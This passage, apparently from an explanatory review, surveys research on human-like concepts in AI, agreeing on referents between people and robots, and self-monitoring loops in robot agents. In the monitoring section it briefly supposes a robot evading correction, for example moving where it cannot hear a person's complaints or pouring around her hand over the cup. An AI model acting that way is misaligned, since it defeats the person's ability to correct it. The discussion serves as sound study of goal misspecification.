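Language may provide some of the match with human concepts. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares vision networks that had the same design, images and random starting points but different training objectives. Networks that learned from a language model's representations matched people's similarity judgements better than networks that learned category labels. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also reports that representations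 from text-trained models converge on a shared structure that predicts people's judgements.

This doesn't show that any intelligent system would develop the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models. Models also learn from much of the same human writing and photographs, which could explain some of the agreement. If so, a system that learned mainly from its own trial and error might not develop them.

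The natural abstraction hypothesis is harder to test, because researchers first have to define which summaries are natural. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the work in 2023 and found few experiments and a gap between its theorems and its main claims. The results on convergence between models support the hypothesis's general prediction but don't show that models converge for the reason Wentworth gives.

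Even if models converged completely, they would converge on how the world is, which may not be how people see it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a 16th-century alchemist trying to learn from a modern chemist. The two know the same materials but would struggle to explain themselves to each other. A very capable AI may be in the chemist's position, with people in the alchemist's. The concept of a knife is probably useful to anyone who deals with sharp objects, but whether somebody is "still using" a mug depends partly on manners, which a machine has little reason to learn about unless it deals with people.

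### Fifty actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, directly tested whether a closer match with human concepts helps a model learn human values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper." Two hundred people rated the similarity of pairs of actions, and another 200 rated individual actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty. The study also used similarity tables from 20 language models.

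The learner was a simple statistical program whose only information about what the actions meant was a language model's similarity table. In each of 1,000 rounds, it picked one of ten actions and received roughly the score people had given that action. It practised on 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

The similarity table lets the learner apply feedback on one action to others. Suppose a robot gets a score of −10 for leaving a bread knife near a toddler and another −10 for leaving a razor there. It then has to estimate the score for leaving scissors. In a simplified case that Wynn and colleagues work out, the estimate is:

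c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two known scores, p is the similarity between the two old actions, and c is the similarity of the new action to each of them. Let p be 0.5. If the robot agrees with people that c is 0.6, it estimates a score of −8. If it instead sorts objects by table setting and puts c at 0.15, it estimates −2 and may well try the scissors.

The results mostly matched the theory's predictions. For morality, a model's representational alignment had a correlation of 0.63 with the learner's average score on new actions and −0.69 with the number of bad actions, meaning those that people had rated below 50. Closer alignment went with higher scores on new actions for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was an action's difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on the individual.

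During practice, the evidence for safety was weaker. Better-aligned learners tended to take slightly more bad actions for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty (correlations from 0.10 to 0.22). Wynn and colleagues found that these learners took more actions just below the cutoff but far fewer severe ones. That is arguably safer, but the result depends on where the cutoff is set.

In a control experiment, the learner took an average of 38 immoral actions in 1,000 rounds of practice when it used people's own similarity table, and 594 when it used a table based on the number of characters in each description. When the score depended on the number of characters instead, the length table worked better during practice. A useful representation has to fit what the learner is trying to learn, as with the knife and scissors.

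It also makes the human table's success less surprising. Someone comparing theft with refusing to pay a taxi driver will probably notice that both are wrong, so people's similarity judgements may already contain some of their moral judgements and give the learner part of the answer before it starts learning.

The correlations come from only 20 language models, which differed in much more than their alignment with people. Some other difference might have given the better models both closer alignment and more useful tables. Wynn and colleagues partly address this by gradually mixing the human table into each model's own, and every model improved as the human share increased. But this adds people's moral judgements along with their concepts, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

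### From the toy task to a chatbot

Wynn and colleagues also gave nine language models the task directly and told them to choose the action that would earn the most reward. Most averaged less than one immoral action. Alignment correlated only weakly with average score (0.10) and with immoral actions (−0.16). Wynn and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to a ceiling effect, since companies have already trained such models extensively on human preferences.

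The statistical learner needed the similarity table because it had no other information. A chatbot's training text includes many discussions of theft, so it can learn what people think of stealing a quarter without trying it. Similarity might matter more in cases that people rarely write about, but a test on 50 familiar actions can't show whether it does.

The task is also much simpler than most real ones. Every action gets immediate, honest feedback, and no action affects what happens next. A household robot might hear a complaint hours later, or never, and one mistake can cause another. Most importantly, the experiment rewards the learner for matching people's ratings, so it tests how quickly a system that already aims at human approval learns which actions earn it. A system with some other aim could use the same similarity table to do harm.

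### When more alignment is worse

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that increasing representational alignment doesn't always help. Their theory treats teaching as a series of comparisons, such as "Is a knife closer to scissors than to a spoon?" If the teacher and the learner disagree about a fraction ε of these, each answer carries less information. Compared with perfect agreement, the number of comparisons the learner needs grows by a factor of:

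1 / (1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε))

With 10% disagreement, a learner needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons as with none, and with 30%, about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers are useless. But at 90%, the factor falls back to 1.9, because a learner that knows the answers are usually backwards can reverse them. The table-setting model disagrees with people on every comparison between the knife, spoon and scissors, so once it knows this, it can learn from those comparisons as well as if it agreed on all of them.

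This predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst results in the middle. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found roughly this pattern when they compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 human similarity judgements. On ImageNet-A, the five models with the highest alignment averaged 60% accuracy, compared with 10% for the five nearest the average alignment and 31% for the five with the lowest. Models with high or low alignment also tended to learn new categories from a few examples better than those in the middle. They conclude that a close match with people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

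The evidence for the high end of the curve is more convincing than the evidence for the low end. Muttenthaler and colleagues later got similar benefits by deliberately increasing alignment. The five lowest models, however, may have done well for unrelated reasons. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that nearly all models from one family, BEiT, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. These models seem unlikely to have reversed people's comparisons and learned to flip them back.

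Alignment also predicted only about 20% of the differences in how well models learned from one example, even on images similar to those used to measure alignment. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits. Alignment measured on animals and furniture probably predicts even less about how well a model learns a concept like fairness.

The language models in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues had alignment scores between 0.06 and 0.40, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen near either extreme. In separate simulations, a learner with a badly corrupted similarity table did worse than one that ignored similarity. A developer who makes a model somewhat more human-like should therefore check whether it has improved at the task.

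### Whose concepts?

All these scores use a single standard for "people", usually an average. Suppose half of a group ranks the pairs of knife, spoon and scissors by similarity in danger, and the other half by similarity in table setting. Every pair then has an average rank of 2, which makes all three pairs equally similar, though nobody in the group believes that. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that alignment with a large group's average may not represent any of its members.

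Culture can affect even a simple odd-one-out choice. In 2004 Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Richard Nisbett gave Chinese and American students sets of three words, such as "panda", "monkey" and "banana". The Americans were more likely to group the panda with the monkey, since both are animals, and the Chinese students were more likely to group the monkey with the banana, since monkeys eat bananas. Both groupings make sense, but a model that matched the Americans' choices perfectly would match the Chinese students' choices less well.

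Cultures differ less on some concepts. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people organized words for concrete things in similar ways across languages, cultures and ways of asking, while a language model's organization changed more from one task to another. People may find it easier to agree about animals and tools than about what counts as respectful or fair.

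The value ratings in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. Judgments of some of the 50 actions, such as demanding a recommendation letter after one week of mentoring, depend heavily on local custom. A learner that did well on the ratings would have learned what these people thought. Wynn and colleagues warn against using the ratings to certify a model as safe or moral.

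Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgement contains mistakes and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable even within one culture. For example, people can underestimate a familiar danger, and a robot that copied their concepts exactly would underestimate it too.

Collecting more varied ratings would help, but averaging them into one table would hide the differences again. A robot could instead keep several ways of grouping objects and work out which one applies. It would need to do this even in a single household, because a person who groups a knife with a spoon when setting the table will group it with scissors when a toddler walks in.

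## Can people and machines agree on what they are referring to?

A person and a robot can have the same concept of a cup and still disagree about which cup is meant. Suppose the robot faces north across a kitchen worktop, and a person on the other side faces south. Between them is a kettle, with a cup of tea to its east and a cup of descaler to its west. The person says, "Pass me the cup left of the kettle." She means the tea, which is on her left. But the descaler is on the robot's left, so if the robot goes by its own view, it will hand her the descaler.

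The two differ in their *spatial frame of reference*, the viewpoint that gives words such as "left" and "behind" their direction. She didn't specify a viewpoint, so better concepts of cups and kettles won't help.

### Whose left?

Her request has three possible readings. In the speaker-centred reading, "left" means her left. In the listener-centred reading, it means the robot's left. In the object-centred reading, it means the kettle's own left, which exists only if the kettle has a front. In the table, the spout counts as the front.

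| Reading | Direction the viewpoint faces | Cup "left of the kettle" |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-centred | South | Eastern |
| Listener-centred | North | Western |
| Object-centred, spout towards the person | North | Western |
| Object-centred, spout towards the robot | South | Eastern |
| Object-centred, spout towards one of the cups | East or west | Neither |

Languages also differ in how they assign directions to objects. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a ball, which has no front. English speakers usually treat the side nearest to them as the front but keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers tend to call the far side the front. Tamil speakers tend to treat the near side as the front, as English speakers do, but swap left and right, so the ball's left is on the speaker's right. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr,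 an Australian language, use only compass directions, which would have prevented the mix-up in the kitchen.

Once the robot knows which viewpoint the person is using, it can translate with very little arithmetic. Let h be the direction in which a viewer faces and v the cup's position relative to the kettle, with east and north as the positive directions. The cup is on the viewer's left if

hₓ × v_y − h_y × vₓ > 0

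The western cup is at v = (−1, 0). For the robot, h = (0, 1), and the result is 1, so the cup is on its left. For the person, h = (0, −1), and the result is −1, so the cup is on her right.

But the formula doesn't determine whose h the robot should use. Always using the speaker's would be a mistake, because people often adapt to a robot. Lee and colleagues cite 2006 research in which people preferred to give directions from the robot's viewpoint to make things easier for it.

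### Present, accept, repair

People have the same problem with each other, and they usually solve it by talking. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described this process in 1991. One person *presents* something, such as "the cup left of the kettle". The other *accepts* it by giving some evidence of understanding, perhaps by saying "okay" or reaching for a cup. If the evidence suggests a misunderstanding, one of them *repairs* it ("No, my left"). This is grounding in the conversational sense. The two people only need to be confident enough for their purpose, so they would check more carefully if one cup held descaler than if both held tea.

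Agreeing on what is being referred to depends largely on *joint attention*, in which two people attend to the same thing and each can tell that the other is doing so. *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2016) quotes Clark's point that people have to become confident that they are attending to the same thing, and that being able to see the same things isn't enough.

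A robot can show what it is attending to without speaking. *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kwok, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) traces work on joint attention in robots back to the 1990s and describes research on "legible" movement, in which a robot moves so that people can tell what it intends to do. If the kitchen robot's arm swings clearly towards the western cup from the start, the person can object before it gets there.

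People also describe objects in many different ways. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) lists seven kinds of information that pick out an object: its category, its physical properties, a pointing gesture, its relation to other things, its position, its use and earlier mentions of it. In one dataset the paper examines, three people watched the same video of a simulated robot putting a piece of potato on a counter. One identified the counter by a blue plate, and the other two by a loaf of bread. This variety makes language harder for a robot to interpret, but it also lets a person try another description if the first fails, such as "the chipped one" instead of "the left one".

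### When the robot sees less than the person

Chai and colleagues studied a more basic mismatch, in which two parties look at the same scene but one recognises much less of it. They first simulated this with pairs of people. A "director" saw the original picture and had to teach a "matcher" the names of some objects in it. The matcher saw only a crude version produced by a simple computer-vision program.

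In one conversation, the director mentioned a blue cup, and the matcher replied that it wasn't a cup but a blue square. The director went along with this and said that a yellow pepper was right underneath it. They never agreed on what the blue thing was but could still use it as a landmark. Reference apparently requires much less conceptual agreement than one might expect.

Chai and colleagues built this into software for interpreting what people say. The program draws up one network of the objects and relations a person mentioned, and another of those the camera detected. It then looks for the best overall match, so a wrong label on one object matters less if its neighbours fit. In tests where the vision program failed to recognise 85% of the objects, this method correctly identified 66% of the unrecognised ones. In other tests, allowing for exchanges like the one about the blue square raised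 accuracy by more than 18 percentage points. When the matcher introduces the square, the program already has a record of which object is meant, which leaves fewer possible matches.

The mismatch also affects what a robot should say. A standard approach is to generate the shortest description that singles out an object. In simulations, Chai and colleagues' version of this approach was 84.2% accurate when the program's perception was perfect, but only 45% accurate when it wasn't. They then trained a program to give its description in instalments. It might say "under the pepper", wait for a "yes", mention a group of three objects, wait again, and then describe the object it meant. Online participants identified the right object 68.9% of the time, compared with 47.2% for a single description. The instalments also gave listeners more information in total, so the chance to respond may not explain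 the whole gain.

In a further experiment, people taught a physical robot the names of objects. Chai and colleagues varied how many of the objects the robot failed to recognise (a few, at 10% or 30%, or most, at 60% or 90%) and how it responded to the person. It either just accepted or rejected what the person said ("Got it"), or also described what it perceived ("I see something there, it is an orange bottle").

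The extra descriptions helped the robot learn significantly more names correctly when it recognised few objects, but made no difference when it recognised most of them. Yet people were more likely to believe that the robot had learned everything when it gave only the short replies. An "okay" can therefore make people confident in common ground that doesn't exist, which Chai and colleagues consider worse than an obvious failure. If the kitchen robot answers "Got it" and reaches for the descaler, the person has less reason to be watching its hand.

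Having a body helped in one respect, because it let the robot point. In another experiment, in which the robot misrecognised 73% of the objects, it did consistently better when it could do so. Tracking people's eyes to see whether they had understood worked less well than listening to their replies, because gaze was too noisy. Kwok and colleagues are more optimistic, and report that in their later work gaze gave strong clues to which object a person meant.

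### Seeing from someone else's side

Ideally, a vision-language model in the kitchen robot would work out what the person sees without a long exchange. Lee and colleagues tested nine such models, all from 2024 or earlier, on COMFORT, a set of computer-generated scenes.

In the main test, a basketball moves in 10-degree steps around an object with a clear front, such as a car, a dog or a laptop. A woman also stands in the scene, facing right. The model answers questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" Some questions specify the camera's, the woman's or the car's viewpoint. "Yes" is correct if the ball is anywhere on the named side, not counting the two positions exactly on the boundary. That leaves 17 of the 36 positions, so a model that always says yes scores 47.2%. Several models got exactly that score.

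Most of the better models used the camera's viewpoint when the question didn't specify one, as English speakers usually do. GPT-4o answered 78.3% of questions correctly when told to use the camera's viewpoint. Its average across all three viewpoints was 60.3%, so it averaged only about 51% from the other two. InternLM-XComposer2 was the most accurate model from the camera's viewpoint, at 85.6%, but it was also close to chance from the others.

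Even from the camera's viewpoint, the models' grasp of space was uneven. GPT-4o correctly answered about 92% of questions about "left" but only 59% of those about "in front of". Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, using machine-translated questions, and found that it followed the English convention even in Tamil and Hausa.

Lee and colleagues suspect the models learned this from pictures on the internet, which people usually describe as they appear on the screen. A kitchen robot with one of these models would probably have passed the descaler, and telling it to take the person's viewpoint wouldn't have reliably helped. Newer models may do much better. The arithmetic is also simple enough for a separate program, provided the robot can detect where people are and which way they face.

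### Two people in different corners of a room

In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) tested both speaking and listening by placing a speaker and a listener at different points in realistic 3D models of rooms, with three balls that both could see. The speaker saw one ball in blue and had to describe where it was so that the listener, who saw all three in red, could pick it out. The listener couldn't ask questions, and in 74% of the scenes couldn't see the speaker, so "closest to me" would have been of little use there.

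When one person described a ball and another had to pick it out, they succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. People found the right ball in 64.9% of scenes when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and in 55.7% when the open model LLaVA-1.5 did. Models were also worse than people at picking out the ball from a person's description, and the best of them, Ferret, was right for 69.2% of descriptions.

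People mentioned the listener's viewpoint ("on your left") much more often than the models did. The models mostly described the ball's position relative to other objects in the room. This can work well, since a doorway is in the same place for everyone, but only if the description is accurate. When LLaVA-1.5 referred to other objects, listeners found the right ball just 61.2% of the time.

Tang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on its own successes and failures, so nobody had to write correct descriptions for it to copy. The model described the blue ball in 200 scenes, and three people guessed which ball it meant each time. If a listener chose the wrong ball, the training treated the description as fitting that ball better than the intended one.

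| Speaker | Listeners who chose the right ball | Average length of description, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 before training | 58.9% | 61.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 after training | 69.3% | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 78.9 |
| People | 90.6% | 15.8 |

The training rewarded success and not brevity, yet the descriptions shortened to almost exactly the length of people's. Among the descriptions that Tang and colleagues examined by hand, the share that mentioned the listener's viewpoint rose from 3.2% to 20.6%.

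This is fairly good evidence that communicating successfully can teach a model to take other people's viewpoints into account with no new senses, since the model had the same picture of the room before and after training. But it may have learned that phrases like "on your left" tend to work, and not have become much better at judging what is on the listener's left. It remained 21 percentage points behind people, and 36% of the descriptions examined from it were still ambiguous. Training on human-written descriptions of the same scenes worked nearly as well (68.2%), though it takes more human effort.

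### Models that don't check

Tang and colleagues allowed only one description per scene, so their experiment couldn't show whether models repair misunderstandings. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues measured how often language models do the conversational work that Clark and Brennan described. They took 300 written conversations between people, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charity donation. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own reply.

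Shaikh and colleagues counted three kinds of reply. Clarifying questions check what the other person meant ("Oh, like a head girl?"). Follow-up questions ask for more information. Acknowledgements, such as "I see", show understanding. On average, the model's replies were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these.

| Share of replies | Emotional support: people | Emotional support: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: people | Teaching: GPT-3.5 |
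|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 1.1% | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

The headline figure probably exaggerates the problem slightly, because Shaikh and colleagues counted an acknowledgement only if the reply contained nothing else. People often send just "I see", which counts, but a chatbot's "I understand" followed by three paragraphs of advice does not. The gap in clarifying questions is harder to dismiss, though people didn't ask many of those either.

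Training on human preferences may be partly responsible. Shaikh and colleagues compared versions of the open model Mistral before and after such training. After it, the model's choices of when to ask or acknowledge matched people's less closely for all three kinds of reply, although the margins of error were wide. This may be because raters prefer getting a complete answer over being asked a question, even when the answer relies on a guess.

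It seems fairly easy to make a model ask more questions, but much harder to make it ask them at the right time. When Shaikh and colleagues added an instruction meant to reduce the problem, 42.3% of GPT-3.5's emotional-support replies contained a follow-up question, well above the rate for people. Clarifying questions rose only to 1.2%, and they didn't come at the points where people had asked them. These results are from 2023, so they are better evidence of a way training can go wrong than of how current chatbots behave.

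### Writing down what both sides know

A machine can also keep an explicit record of what it and the person each know. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) proposes this for military software. An operator who mentions "the threats on the left" might mean the left of the screen or the left of a friendly aircraft. The software would have three models: Me for what it believes, They for what it thinks the operator believes, and We for what it thinks they have established together.

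In the kitchen, the robot would record in Me where the two cups are and what they hold. It would record in They that the person is facing south, with the eastern cup on her left. It would add nothing to We about which cup she wants until she had confirmed it. If the two later discovered that they had meant different cups, the robot could correct the entry in We and anything it had concluded from it.

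*Artificial cognition for social human–robot interaction* (Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues, 2017) describes a working system that turns what a robot perceives into statements such as "BOOK1 isOn TABLE". The system also models what the people around the robot can see and believe. If someone asks for "another book", the system looks for a book other than the one they have just discussed.

Keeping such records could also cause a noticeable delay. With about 100 categories and 200 individual items, this system took around a tenth of a second to work out the consequences of a change. Its knowledge base also mostly left out uncertainty, which matters when a robot can't tell whose left a person means.

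Kwok and colleagues want to make an explicit world model central to human-robot work. They argue that a robot's reliability depends on what the people around it want and expect. Engineers can't check all of this in advance, so the robot and the person should build and update a model of the situation as they work. Such a model commits the robot to one interpretation, which the person can inspect and correct. They accept that hand-built models don't scale to the complexity of real surroundings, and they look to systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. The model would also have to be simple enough to update in real time but detailed enough to be useful.

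Their position paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that such a robot would work better than one that learns to map camera images directly to movements. The best support for their position here is indirect. Chai and colleagues' robot learned more names when it described what it perceived, but the descriptions were spoken, and the gain appeared only when the robot's perception was poor.

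Calling such a model shared is also a little misleading, because only the robot stores it. The "We" in Wray and colleagues' proposal is the software's estimate of the common ground, and the operator may believe something else. To find out whether they agree, the operator and the robot still have to present information, accept that it has been understood, and repair misunderstandings.

### Sharing a viewpoint or translating between two

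Two parties can agree on a referent without sharing a viewpoint. In Tang and colleagues' study, pairs of people usually did so from different parts of a room, with only one message. Sharing a viewpoint also doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose the robot rolls round the worktop and stands beside the person, so that both face south. If the kettle's spout points towards them, the kettle's own left is on their right, so "the cup left of the kettle" could still mean the cup on either side.

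Standing side by side helps because the speaker-centred and listener-centred readings then pick out the same cup. A robot that is bad at taking other viewpoints might benefit from moving next to the person. But for most purposes, being able to translate between viewpoints seems to be enough, as long as the robot can tell where the person is and can find out whose viewpoint she is using.

Translation also requires a feature the robot can detect. If the person asks for "the warm one" and the robot has no temperature sensor, it can't identify the cup by working out what she can feel. She can instead say "the one by the toaster", just as the director got around the missing cup by accepting a blue square. If nothing the robot can detect separates the two cups, she'll have to point.

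All of this concerns which cup she *means*. If she has forgotten that the descaler is in the western cup and asks for that cup, a robot that can only work out which cup she means will hand her the descaler.

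## Does monitoring its own progress keep an agent on the goal people meant?

A robot that has picked out the right cup still has to fill it, carry it and notice if something goes wrong. It can do this with a self-monitoring loop, which checks its progress against a reference value. Some researchers hope such loops could also keep a powerful AI from doing things nobody wanted.

### Borrowing self-control from people

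In *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, the psychologist Mark Muraven (2017) points out that people rarely behave like the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. Even a keen paperclip collector eats, sleeps and phones friends. Muraven thinks this is because of how people regulate themselves, and he suggests building AI agents that regulate themselves in the same way.

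His basic loop has four parts. One monitors the current state and another tracks the ideal state. A comparator measures the gap between them, and an output function acts to close it. For example, if someone building a shed runs out of nails, buying nails becomes more urgent. If the store is closed, she may paint the trim instead.

People run many of these loops at once, in a hierarchy. Texting someone serves the goal of making a friend, which serves the need to feel connected. The top goals are a few needs that Muraven thinks evolution gave everyone, such as survival, competence and social connection. The higher a goal is, the less readily the agent should drop it. If one friend doesn't pick up the phone, a lonely person calls another. Engineers would only have to specify the top goals, because the agent could discover the lower ones by exploring.

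The top goals also conflict. Wanting to feel competent can lead someone to take risks that threaten their survival. Muraven considers this conflict essential, because an agent with several goals to satisfy is less likely to go to extremes for any one of them.

Muraven adds a fatigue process to stop the agent getting stuck. To concentrate on one goal, a person has to suppress the others, and this suppression weakens over time. Eventually another goal takes over, even if the first was going well. Muraven says this is why people stop working, playing video games or even taking heroin, at least for a while.

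### Are people a good model?

Muraven assumes that evolution and upbringing have made people's pursuit of goals optimal, though he grants that their behaviour sometimes isn't. He treats addiction and obsession as failures of self-regulation. That makes the assumption hard to test, since anyone who pursues a goal to a ruinous extreme is counted as someone whose self-regulation has failed.

It also overlooks people whose effective self-control serves a terrible goal. Muraven mentions a dictator who jails his opponents and persuades himself that this is good for society, but he expects people's self-regulation to limit such self-deception. A dictator can have a balanced life, with regular meals and plenty of time for his family, and still jail his opponents. Much of the restraint on people comes from others, who can refuse to cooperate or call the police. An AI much faster or more capable than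 the people around it might not face the same restraint.

The evidence for fatigue, which psychologists call *ego depletion*, is also weaker than Muraven suggests when he calls it extensive. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. A second large collaboration, published in 2021, also found very little. People do get tired of things, so these results count more against the proposed mechanism than against the everyday observation. An engineer could program fatigue into a machine whether or not people have it.

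Fatigue might not be a good idea, though, because it limits how long an agent pursues good goals as well as bad ones. A kitchen robot watching a pan of hot oil shouldn't wander off just because it has been watching for a long time. Muraven allows fatigue to weaken when a goal is important. But then designers have to tell the agent which goals are important enough, and they could get that wrong too.

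### Filling the cup to the wrong line

A more basic problem is that a loop can work perfectly and still aim at the wrong target. Someone asks the kitchen robot for a cup of water. The robot sets its reference value at 250 ml, which is a standard cup in many recipes. She only wanted 150 ml, enough to swallow a tablet. At each step, the robot pours half of what is still missing:

new level = old level + (250 − old level) / 2

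| Step | Water in the cup (ml) | Error the robot monitors (ml) | Error by the person's aim (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 | 150 |
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 25 |
| 2 | 187.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 218.75 | 31.25 | 68.75 |

The robot gets closer to its own target at every step. Measured against her target, it does well for one step and then gets steadily worse, with its error approaching 100 ml, the difference between the two targets. A more accurate sensor would only make the robot reach the wrong level more reliably.

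Pouring more slowly would also give her more time to say "That's enough." This robot passes 150 ml on its second step, but if it poured only a tenth of the missing amount each time, it would pass 150 ml on the ninth. The extra time only helps if the robot takes her words as information about the target. If it lowers the reference value to 150 ml after the first step, the level rises to 137.5 and then 143.75 ml, getting closer to both the robot's target and the amount she wants. A robot that treats the hand she puts over the cup as an obstacle may instead try to pour around it.

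The correction has to come from outside the loop, because the water level contains no information about how much she wanted. It could come from her, or from general knowledge about how much water people need to take a tablet. In Muraven's hierarchy, it could also come from a higher loop with a goal such as giving her the drink she wants. If she frowned, that loop could lower the pouring loop's target. But the higher loop needs a reference value too. If the robot judges its success by whether she has stopped complaining, it could succeed by moving to where it can't hear her. However many levels there are, no other loop checks the top one. In living bodies, the need to stay alive sets some reference values, but not the one for how much water someone else wants.

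Muraven is more optimistic, arguing that because goals interfere with one another and suppression weakens, "a misspecification in a goal will be corrected in the long run." In the cup example, the robot could have a second goal, saving water, with a reference value of 50 ml. If it gives both goals equal weight and minimises the sum of the squared errors, it pours 150 ml, the amount she wanted. But if the second reference value is 200 ml, it pours 225 ml. The robot pours the average of its two targets, which is right only if the mistakes in them cancel out.

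Muraven could reply that the top goals should themselves serve human welfare, so their average won't be far wrong. That may be true, but then most of the safety comes from choosing the right goals, which is the problem people hoped the loops would make easier. He also reports no working agent, so his paper doesn't show how well the balance would hold.

None of this makes loops useless. When the target is right, they can help a great deal, and robots provide good evidence of that.

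### Robots with and without feedback

In 2022, Google researchers built SayCan, a system that lets a language model plan a robot's actions. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of language models suggesting things a robot can't do. A model asked for help with a spilled drink may recommend a vacuum cleaner even if there isn't one.

SayCan therefore multiplies two probabilities for each skill the robot has. The language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step, and a second model uses the camera image to estimate how likely the robot is to succeed at it. If no sponge is in view, "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but 0.1 for success, which gives 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 0.27, so the robot looks for one.

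Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose suitable steps for 84% of them and carried out 74% successfully. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

SayCan gets some feedback, because it looks at the scene again before each step. But it adds every step to its record of the plan whether or not the step worked, so if the sponge slips out of the gripper, the robot may still go to deliver it.

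To fix this, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, gave the language model short written reports on whether the last skill had succeeded and which objects were in the scene. In some of their 120 evaluations, people interfered to make the robot's skills fail.

| Kitchen tasks completed | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
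| Moving around and handling objects, with interference | 0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers, with interference | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All tasks, with and without interference | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

People supplied the object reports in the kitchen, so the robot did only part of this monitoring itself. In a separate tabletop test with automatic object recognition, both reports together raised success from 20% to 90%, though Huang and colleagues ran each of the two tasks only ten times. They had also made the arm less accurate to give it more mistakes to recover from.

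Feedback introduced errors of its own. If the success detector missed a success, the robot repeated an action that had already worked. If it reported a success that hadn't happened, the robot carried on as though it had. Sometimes the language model ignored the reports and proposed using objects that weren't there.

The success detector also checked only whether the robot had carried out a skill. If the robot brought a sponge to someone who wanted a mop, the detector would report a success. In some demonstrations the goal changed partway through, but only because a person gave the robot a new instruction and later told it to finish the previous task. The robot switched correctly both times.

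### Asking before acting

A robot could avoid some of these mistakes by asking about the target before it starts. But if it asked about everything, it might save people little work. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a system called KnowNo to decide when a question is worth asking.

In one example, a robot is told to "Place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists up to four possible actions, and the system always adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score, and a method called *conformal prediction* sets the score an option needs to be kept. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, but if there are more, it asks the person to choose.

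Conformal prediction sets the cutoff using past cases in which the right answer is known. Say the developers want the right option to survive at least 80% of the time, and they have nine past scenes. In each scene, they record the model's confidence in the option the person really wanted:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10

If a tenth scene comes from the same mix of situations, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being at least as high as the eighth score, 0.30. The robot therefore keeps every option that scores 0.30 or more. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90, the robot goes ahead.

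With N past scenes and an allowed error rate ε, the scores are ranked from highest to lowest, and the cutoff is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenes. The method doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. If the model is bad at telling right options from wrong ones, more options pass the cutoff and the robot asks more often.

In one test, a robot arm that could ask for help sorted toy food according to preferences it knew only in part. It succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. For a mobile robot in an office kitchen, asking raised the success rate from 51% to 76%, and the robot asked in 67% of trials. These results are from 2023, and better models should need to ask less.

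KnowNo comes closer than the other systems to solving the cup problem, because its past cases record what people wanted. If "pour 150 ml" and "pour 250 ml" both passed the cutoff, the robot would ask. Russell's machine, which starts out unsure what people want, would have a similar reason to ask.

The guarantee holds only if the robot has a correct description of the objects, can carry out the chosen action and gets an honest, accurate answer. A person who has forgotten that there is descaler in a cup won't give an accurate answer. New requests also have to resemble past ones. The 80% target is an average over all requests, so a robot could meet it while getting most of its rare, dangerous requests wrong.

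### Noticing failure and recovering from it

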